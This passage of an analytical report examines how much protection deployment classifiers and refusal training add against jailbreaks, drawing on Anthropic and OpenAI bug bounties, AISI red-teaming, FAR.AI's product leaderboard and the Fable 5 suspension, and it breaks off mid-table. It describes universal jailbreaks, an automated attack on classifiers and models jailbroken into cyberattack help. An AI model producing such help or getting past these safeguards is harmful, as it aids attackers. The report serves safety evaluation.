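On Llama-2, the same type of probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts. The attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests when the model was unguarded, so the probe mostly blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. The share of attacks a classifier blocks does not show how much protection it adds unless testers also run the attacks without it.

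A company also cannot work out the strength of a combined system from separate tests of its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a system of six safeguards, leaving out the guard model. When they tested each safeguard separately, 47 per cent of requests got past all six, but attacks on the combined system succeeded on 57 per cent. The best single safeguard allowed 65 per cent, so adding the other five helped, but less than half as much as one would expect from the separate tests.

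### Off-the-shelf classifiers

FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and the AI Security Institute built an open system with the same basic layout as Anthropic's, which outsiders cannot inspect. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) placed input and output classifiers around the open model Qwen3-14B and compared several classifiers that anyone can download. They adjusted each system to refuse 15 per cent of harmless queries, a rate that favours the defence and that they call impractically high.

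Many of the off-the-shelf classifiers performed very poorly against simple, existing attacks. Most did worse on a set of unambiguously dangerous questions than on a broader set that included topics such as disinformation and illegal goods. The best was ShieldGemma, which Google built from its Gemma 2 model. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by prompting plain Gemma 2 with instructions and a few examples. None of the existing attacks succeeded on the dangerous questions when this prompted model was the classifier.

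The researchers then designed an attack specifically for layered safeguards, and it succeeded against the same system on 71 per cent of the dangerous questions. A version they prepared without access to the system succeeded on 33 per cent. The earlier score of zero showed only that the existing attacks were unsuited to this kind of defence.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, also found that classifier-based defences gave limited protection and caused some refusals of harmless requests. Their tests without added defences, on two small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, are more informative about a stolen model. All three models refused every undisguised harmful request, but one automated attack succeeded on 88 to 99 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. These figures are close to Anthropic's 86 per cent, although the models,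 questions and graders were different. Refusal training seems to stop people who simply ask, but to do much less against people who use a strong attack.

The weak results for off-the-shelf classifiers are consistent with Anthropic's. General guard models have to recognise many kinds of harm under a fixed policy, while Anthropic trained its classifiers on one narrow domain, with known jailbreaks in the training data. Anthropic's trained classifiers did better than its instructed ones, but in McKenzie and colleagues' tests an instructed model beat a trained one, so training does not always help. A host that adds a general-purpose classifier cannot assume it will get the improvement that Anthropic measured.

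### How the choice of grader changes the rates

Language models graded the replies in all of these tests, and their grades are not fully reliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same model grade the same replies more than once, with settings chosen to minimise randomness. In 4.7 per cent of 6,474 pairs of grades, the two grades differed on whether the reply was harmful. In the main test on Vicuna, grades from a second developer's model matched the first model's on 78 to 87 per cent of a sample of replies.

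Graders can also refuse to judge a reply, because they have refusal training too. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, most of which turned out to be harmful. Counting all of these as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate on unguarded Vicuna from 74 per cent to 66. The rate with the guard model would have stayed at 3 per cent, because the guard model had already blocked nearly everything the grader might have refused to judge. This error would have reduced the guard model's apparent benefit from 71 percentage points to 63.

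Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in a public demonstration of its classifiers in February 2025. Its grader refused to judge about 1 per cent of all submissions and 10 per cent of those for one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 per cent of all submissions.

To check the language models' labels, one of the two researchers labelled 618 replies from the Vicuna test without seeing the automated labels. The researcher judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Most of the sampled replies were difficult to grade automatically, so the disagreement would be smaller across the whole test. Using the human labels where they existed raised the success rates by up to 6 percentage points. Errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 74 to 3 per cent, but they could easily create or hide the difference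 between 22 and 19 per cent.

The measured protection also depends on how harmful a reply must be to count as a successful attack. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. One defence they tested on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was an instruction to analyse the user's intention before answering. It cut one attack's success rate from 88 to 32 per cent, but average harmfulness fell only from 9.4 to 7.0. Many of the newly failed attacks must still have produced fairly harmful replies. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only replies with the highest possible score as successes, a much stricter rule than the one in Anthropic's second comparison.

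The tests also differ in how many attempts they allow. Sharma and colleagues counted every attempt separately. McKenzie and colleagues allowed one of their attacks up to 40 attempts per question and counted the question as answered if any attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, 40 attempts would succeed on about 83 per cent of questions. The true figure would be lower because attempts are not independent. If one disguise fails on a question, similar ones are likely to fail too.

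## Bug bounties and public jailbreak contests

Both Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to attack their guarded systems. Contestants can work for days or weeks and adjust their attacks after seeing what the system blocks, whereas Anthropic's controlled comparisons use fixed attacks. Anthropic has published results from six rounds of this testing, which give a fair idea of how much work it takes to break a guarded system. But nobody in these contests attacked the same model without its classifiers, so the classifiers' share of the difficulty has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

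### Anthropic's first bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran the first bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. They counted 183 as active because each had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The contestants had two months to get answers to the ten CBRN questions. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered.

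None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half the detail of a helpful-only model, and nine answered more than six. At full detail, no report answered more than five, though the most successful contestant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

The easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. A jailbreak has to work on even the hardest question to count as universal, so the choice of questions strongly affects whether a contest finds one. With a slightly easier set, one or more of the nine best reports might have passed. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious actor would need answered.

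The researchers estimated how many hours contestants spent by dividing usage logs into blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person was active and adjusting the totals using hours that some contestants reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually cites reflects the low end of that range. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the whole range could be too high if people exaggerated their hours.

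By the mean estimate, an active contestant spent about 26 hours on the task, and payouts averaged about $20 an hour. Contestants also had little reason to look for attacks that gave more than half the detail, because extra detail didn't increase the payout. People with a stronger motive might have found more.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found an error in the software that delivered the model's replies. The output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but the software could send up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, before it stopped. They did not count the report, which is reasonable in a test of the classifier. A test of the whole system should count it as a failure, because a customer using the same attack on a product with the same error would have received the text.

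To estimate what the bounty result might mean for a real project, Sharma and colleagues put the best contestant's score into their simple model of a project with many steps. They assumed a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40 per cent chance of a partial one. If a partial answer gives a 50 per cent chance of completing the step, as an answer with half the detail does in that model, the chance of completing each step is:

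0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of finishing ten steps is then about 7 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for someone with a universal jailbreak. The paper suggests that the safeguards could reduce the chance by several orders of magnitude for projects with many steps. With these numbers, even a hundredfold reduction would take about 22 steps.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

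Anthropic then gave the public a week in February 2025 to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons. The contest had eight questions, arranged as levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out everyone who failed there.

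Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and change the attack considerably for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Two more people passed the seventh level but not the eighth, even after Anthropic corrected its automatic grader's errors and regraded their submissions.

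Anthropic at first offered no prize. On the third day it announced $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels. Different participants won the two prizes, and Anthropic later paid two other participants $25,000 between them, for a total of $55,000.

The demo's one universal jailbreak does not show that its classifiers were weaker than those in the first bounty. If both systems had yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the first bounty would still have had about a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours (e^(−4,720/3,700)). The two contests also differed in their questions, participants and feedback.

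The demo's feedback made attacks easier than they would be in real use, where attackers have no automatic grader. The demo's grader showed participants whether an answer had enough detail to pass, so they could change one part of an attack, submit it again and keep whatever worked. They averaged nearly 900 chats each, so they could learn a lot this way. In the first bounty, contestants mostly had one retry after learning which answers had passed.

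Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a participant who found a partly successful attack on the first day could still build on it on the sixth. In a real product, the company might have investigated the account or retrained the classifiers by then. The late successes are consistent with participants gradually learning the weaknesses of a fixed system, although the prizes announced on the third day may also have encouraged more effort.

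Other conditions favoured the defence. Participants had only a week to get the model to answer all eight of Anthropic's questions, whereas a real attacker could take longer and might need fewer answers. Anyone who already had a working attack and planned to use it also had good reason not to enter.

### Four campaigns against newer systems

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another invitation-only contest in May, with up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contest closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new contest on Claude Opus 4. The announcement gives no results, but Cunningham and colleagues later reported on campaigns against the same two models, which probably include these contests.

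Cunningham and colleagues compare four classifier systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that contestants found per query sent, because the campaigns varied in size. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. The 95 per cent intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

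| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
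| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail, so they were universal by the standard of the first bounty. The people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. Anthropic's January 2026 summary of this research omits the four that Cunningham and colleagues report and mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers, which it attributes to a bug bounty. That jailbreak is presumably the one from the public demo, since the first bounty found none.

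The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find. No single attack in the bounty got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in this system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a more skilled or better-equipped group would also find none.

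The production system had the best result, with one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that answered all eight questions even at half the detail. The person who found that vulnerability reported 30 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the first vulnerability in each of the other systems took less time to find. But reported discovery times include only the hours of people who succeeded. Contestants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system in total, about 58 times as long. The total is more relevant to someone deciding whether to attempt an attack, because most people who tried found nothing serious.

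### Whether the newer systems are really harder to break

The production system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest design's. But that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and a second would have doubled it.

The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur, is one way to measure this uncertainty. For the production system, the upper limit of the interval is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one vulnerability or none. The expected number at that rate is about 5.57, which over 198 thousand queries is 0.028 per thousand. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding at least one. The expected number is then about 0.025, or 0.0001 per thousand.

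The interval for the oldest design runs from 0.010 to 0.032, so the two intervals mostly overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. The two campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities between them, one of which was in the production system, which received 22 per cent of the queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of finding no more than one of the 14 in the production system. The counts alone therefore do not establish that it is an improvement. If the campaign against the production system had been three times as large and had found three vulnerabilities, the rate would have been the same, but the corresponding chance would have been only about 2 per cent.

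The three newer systems all judge the reply together with the request, and combining their results gives somewhat stronger evidence that this change helped. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest design. If all four systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence, though, because it treats vulnerabilities as independent, and one contestant who finds a good technique may report several versions of it.

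Anthropic also changed the contest between campaigns. For the last two systems it replaced four of the eight questions, and the new ones may have been harder or easier. It gave contestants the old questions with their grading rubrics, which should have helped them. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for answers with at least 75 per cent of the full detail, but it paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. A contestant whose attack worked on six questions might therefore have been less inclined to report it, even though it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

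Even the number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. Queries used up contestants' credits in the earlier campaigns but not in the last two. Free queries encourage people to send more per idea, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query without making the system any safer. Cunningham and colleagues also count queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of the time. The threshold is meant to exclude people who were using the free access for something else, but it makes whose queries count depend partly on the classifiers being tested.

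The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 matters much, because earlier results suggest that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That is plausible, but the production system guarded a still newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and better refusal training in that model could account for part of the production system's lower rate.

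### Bounties with few published results

OpenAI has run similar contests for biological risks but has not published comparable figures. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, each time from a new chat. It offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes and required the prompt to work without setting off moderation. The April 2026 contest for GPT-5.5 reduced the number of questions to five, according to the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

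Participants in the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5 contests had to keep their prompts, the model's replies and their findings confidential. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). We can't tell from the increase whether anyone had won before, since a company might raise a prize because nobody had claimed it, because somebody had, or because its newer models would be more dangerous if jailbroken.

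Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that jailbreaks are outside the scope of its public bounty programme and that it runs periodic private campaigns for some of them. The account of safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes other kinds of red teaming but gives no results from the biology bounties. It says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that OpenAI aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

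Anthropic has published less detail about its more recent testing than about the earlier campaigns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports the company's statement that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The article mentions both internal testing and an external bounty, and the total may cover both. If Fable 5 were as easy to break as the February 2025 public demo, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would have had about a 76 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The result therefore doesn't show whether Fable 5 is much stronger than the demo or no stronger.

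The definition of a universal jailbreak also matters outside contests. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic classed the jailbreak behind this decision as potentially narrow, and that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. If both claims are true, a contest that counted only universal jailbreaks would have missed an attack that a government considered serious enough to act on.

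### The comparison the contests leave out

To measure what the classifiers add, a contest would need some contestants to attack the refusal-only model. The organisers could randomly assign people to the model with or without classifiers, give both groups the same questions, grader and pay, and compare how long they took. Suppose the guarded system took 30 hours to break. The classifiers would have added 29 hours of work if the refusal-only model took one hour to break, but only five if it took 25. The published bounty results are compatible with either. Replaying the bounty prompts without classifiers can't show which is right, because contestants wrote those prompts for a guarded system.

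Some indirect evidence suggests that attackers would have needed much less time to break a refusal-only model. None of the successful attacks in the first bounty used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on such models, although contestants reported in the survey that they had tried ready-made jailbreak templates, role play, encoded text and many other techniques. Someone who can copy a working attack from the internet may need only minutes to break a refusal-only model, whereas no active contestant fully broke the guarded system in two months.

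This is the best evidence from the bounties that the classifiers added a lot of protection, but the amount can't be calculated because Sharma and colleagues do not report how long those well-known attacks would have taken to break the same Claude model on the same ten questions. Their analysis of the best reports found that the most successful contestants mainly exploited the grading, with softened questions or very long answers. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the bounty's success counts understate how well the guarded system held up.

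OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card includes a more direct comparison, although it comes from automated testing in cybersecurity. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks with blocking turned off and 10.0 per cent with the safeguards on. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI added further protections, but that result applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had already studied.

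Without the jailbreak, the model completed 83.6 per cent of the tasks, so the attack barely reduced its ability. If blocking was off in that test too, as seems likely, refusal training did little to stop the model from attempting these tasks. The safeguards around the model would then account for nearly all of the fall from 83 to 10 per cent. Many cybersecurity tasks are legitimate work that OpenAI trains its models to help with, so refusal training may do more in biology, where the company trains the model to refuse more.

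A dispute after the release of Fable 5 shows why it matters which safeguard an attacker has beaten. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the classifiers. It also said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound for customers who use the model through its servers.

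## Specialist red teams and comparisons between deployed products

By early 2026, the red team at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent two years attacking the safeguards of leading AI companies and helping the companies fix the weaknesses it found. It has broken many systems from several companies, so it can compare how much work it takes to defeat different safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties could not provide that comparison because no participant attacked a model without its classifiers.

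### How much work each layer demands

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. That record can't show which safeguards are stronger, because a system broken in ten minutes counts the same as one that took months. The effort each jailbreak required is more informative. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), which describes an attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, notes that getting past a classifier is not enough to obtain a harmful answer, because the model behind it may still refuse. The researchers therefore also needed a jailbreak for the model itself, and a basic human-found one was enough. They write that such jailbreaks "are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifier systems".

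This remark is the closest the published evidence comes to comparing how much effort each layer takes to defeat. AISI's researchers had to defeat both layers of the same products to get answers to the same harmful questions, so differences in skill, motive or topic can't explain why the classifiers took so much more work. A thief with a copy of the weights would have to defeat only the refusal training.

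The remark gives no hours, so "much easier" could mean a tenth of the work or a thousandth. The team could also draw on years of published jailbreaks for language models, while far less was publicly known about attacking these classifiers. Some of the difference in difficulty may come from that published work, which a thief could also use.

OpenAI makes a similar judgement in the GPT-5.6 system card, saying that classifiers and other safeguards make it "much more difficult" for users to get harmful help. It doesn't say how much more difficult either, and it ran the card's jailbreak tests on the model without its full production safeguards.

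### Published times to jailbreak

Xander Davies gave some approximate times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work. He called time a rough measure and did not name the models.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | More than 40 |
| One model, on most harmful topics and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
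| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The increase between the two models is the best known of these results. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government describes it as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That description is broad, since AISI compared two models and measured the increase only for biological misuse. The ten minutes also involved little discovery, because the team used a public attack it already knew. The large ratio therefore partly reflects the difference between using a ready-made attack and developing one.

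Comparing topics within one model is more useful for separating the effects of the layers. The model took five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful topics, a 30-fold difference that Davies attributes to safeguards that companies build for a narrow set of dangerous requests. If biology would also have taken ten minutes without those safeguards, they would account for 4 hours and 50 minutes of the five hours.

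The classifiers' share could be smaller than that. Davies gives both separate classifiers and additional training as examples of such investment, and a company that uses classifiers to block biological misuse probably also trains its model more heavily to refuse in that area. Any protection that came from that training would still be in the weights when they were stolen.

Greater capability alone does not seem to make models robust. AISI and Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a competition in which people attacked many models. The models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted, according to the summary of Davies's talk. Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the same summary. Davies said he had seen much less progress where attackers can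 change the weights directly.

### The automated attack of February 2026

In February 2026 AISI reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and about $210 for OpenAI's, and the researchers used accounts exempt from bans.

Those prices don't include most of the effort. The attack took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled people with less time and smaller budgets.

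The low prices were also measured with an exemption from bans, so they leave out the account safeguards that normally support the classifiers. The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, almost as many as all contestants combined sent in Anthropic's bounty campaign on Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI expects that repeated flags on an ordinary account would lead to a ban. An attacker would then have to keep opening new accounts, which would cost money and give the company more chances to notice.

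Both companies developed mitigations for this attack after AISI told them about it. But AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, and recommends that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### AISI's tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards

The institute has also tested newer OpenAI models on requests for help with cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says the jailbreak took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the changes worked.

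OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and confirms in its own account of the tests that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to then, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones.

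AISI had far more access than a customer would. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Outsiders lack this information, so "often within hours" probably underestimates how long they would need. The result does show that skilled people with this access could quickly find weaknesses in these classifiers.

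The result may not carry over to biology. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of harmful conversations in biology but only 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity. Misuse is harder to identify in cybersecurity because legitimate and malicious work look much more alike there.

OpenAI calls the safeguards around GPT-5.6 its most robust yet, but in its jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was about as robust on its own as GPT-5.5. On a set of severe biology requests, 94.3 per cent of Sol's replies were safe, down from 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, and Sol also refused fewer harmless requests. Most of the improvement in robustness seems to have come from the safeguards around the model. If so, someone who stole GPT-5.6 Sol would face refusals no stronger than GPT-5.5's.

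### FAR.AI's comparison of four products

AISI rarely publishes results that let readers compare named products. FAR.AI, which had earlier built an open system of layered classifiers, published such a comparison in July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the companies' ordinary developer interfaces, so their attacks faced whatever safeguards each company had in place.

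The researchers prepared 1,500 attacks for each model by combining known jailbreak techniques. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together the other 500. None of the attacks adapted to the model's replies.

Running every attack on every question would have been too expensive, so the researchers first screened the attacks on small sets of questions and dropped those that got answers to fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cybersecurity. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 per cent) in one domain. A reply counted as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on its subject and contained at least half of the harmful details listed in a rubric.

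| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an even lower price, $24, for Grok in cybersecurity alone.

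The figures for Grok and Gemini are average costs for someone who already has FAR.AI's software. The figure for the other two products is a statistical lower limit that depends on how long the researchers searched. If 3 in every 1,000 attacks of this kind were universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time (0.997^1,000). A larger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher minimum cost for the same product.

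The automated grader may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent and fall short of the threshold. In biology the grader missed 33 per cent, so even an attack that always worked would fall short. The grader may miss fewer successes from strong attacks because they produce clearer answers, which would help explain how so many attacks on Grok passed. Even so, where the count was zero, a few attacks could still have worked on most requests.

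None of this changes the ranking. The products differ so much that the order would reverse only if the grader were wrong about the best-defended products in nearly every case.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate the classifiers

The gap between $58 and $14,200 can't be attributed to classifiers alone, because the four products contain different models, which their developers trained to refuse in different ways. Each model can also reason before it answers, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The test shows whether an attack got through the whole product, but not which layer stopped the attacks that failed.

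At least three of the four companies use deployment classifiers. Anthropic described the ones around Fable 5 when it launched the model. OpenAI runs classifiers that read GPT-5.6 Sol's activations and pause a suspicious reply while another check determines whether to block it. It also runs a two-stage topic filter like the one in ChatGPT agent. Kramár and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but it isn't clear whether these covered Gemini 3.1 Pro on the interface FAR.AI used. It also isn't clear which classifiers, if any, SpaceXAI had placed around Grok 4.5. The comparison therefore doesn't set two products with classifiers against two without, and the breadth and quality of the classifiers probably matter more than whether a company has any.

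Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their checks with undisguised requests about chemistry and explosives support this to some extent. All the models refused almost all of these requests, so the weaker products did not simply lack refusal training, and the differences appeared under attack. But refusal training can also differ in how well it withstands attack. To separate its effect from that of the classifiers, the companies would have to let FAR.AI run the same 1,500 attacks with the classifiers switched off.

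Changes from one version to the next are just as hard to interpret. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other domains. Either a new biology classifier or more refusal training in biology could produce that pattern.

Fable 5's safeguards have also changed since the test. Anthropic loosened the biology classifier on 7 August, a few weeks later, which cut biology requests redirected to a less capable model by about 85 per cent. The change may have reduced protection only slightly, but that cannot be confirmed from FAR.AI's July figures.

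### Reconciling FAR.AI's zeros with other claims

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month that OpenAI reported that AISI had repeatedly succeeded in attacking it. The two teams' results had also differed on GPT-5.5. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks and excluded methods that adapt to the target, while AISI's experts could adapt and, for GPT-5.6, could watch the safeguards work. Both results can be right if these products resist combinations of familiar techniques but not a specialist team that studies them. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard and does not claim that passing models are secure.

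People regularly post harmful-looking replies from new models soon after release. Davies explains that these posts do not necessarily contradict the companies' results, because a model that takes five hours to break on biological misuse may take ten minutes on a topic its developer has not specially protected. A toxic reply on another subject is therefore weak evidence about the model's safeguards against biological misuse.

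In the dispute over the claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but a handful of published examples could not meet FAR.AI's standard of 54 successes out of 72, and readers usually can't tell how many other attempts failed. The claim doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which also does little to support it.

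The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol because the developer confirmed the testers' findings. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also refers to a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and argues that outside researchers need better ways to report their findings. Without a common procedure, companies can too easily dismiss serious findings, and researchers can exaggerate minor ones.

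Companies also leave some bypasses open by choice. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes one that the security company LayerX found in Claude, which was still open weeks after LayerX reported it. Closing it might have hindered hackers, but it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. A public test that counted this bypass as a classifier failure would measure Anthropic's policy as much as its technology.

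### Why the US government stopped access to Fable 5

A reported bypass led the US government to place export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. The controls also covered Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, and barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

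The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Anthropic objected at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

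After reviewing the report, Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By this account, the researchers had got past a block that Anthropic imposed only as a precaution. Anthropic had a stake in this conclusion because the product was its own, though it worked with the government and Amazon on the review.

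Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. The company had dealt with the problem in less than three weeks by changing the service around the model.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria and said it was working on a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later published a similar draft framework for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that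 the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

The draft gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
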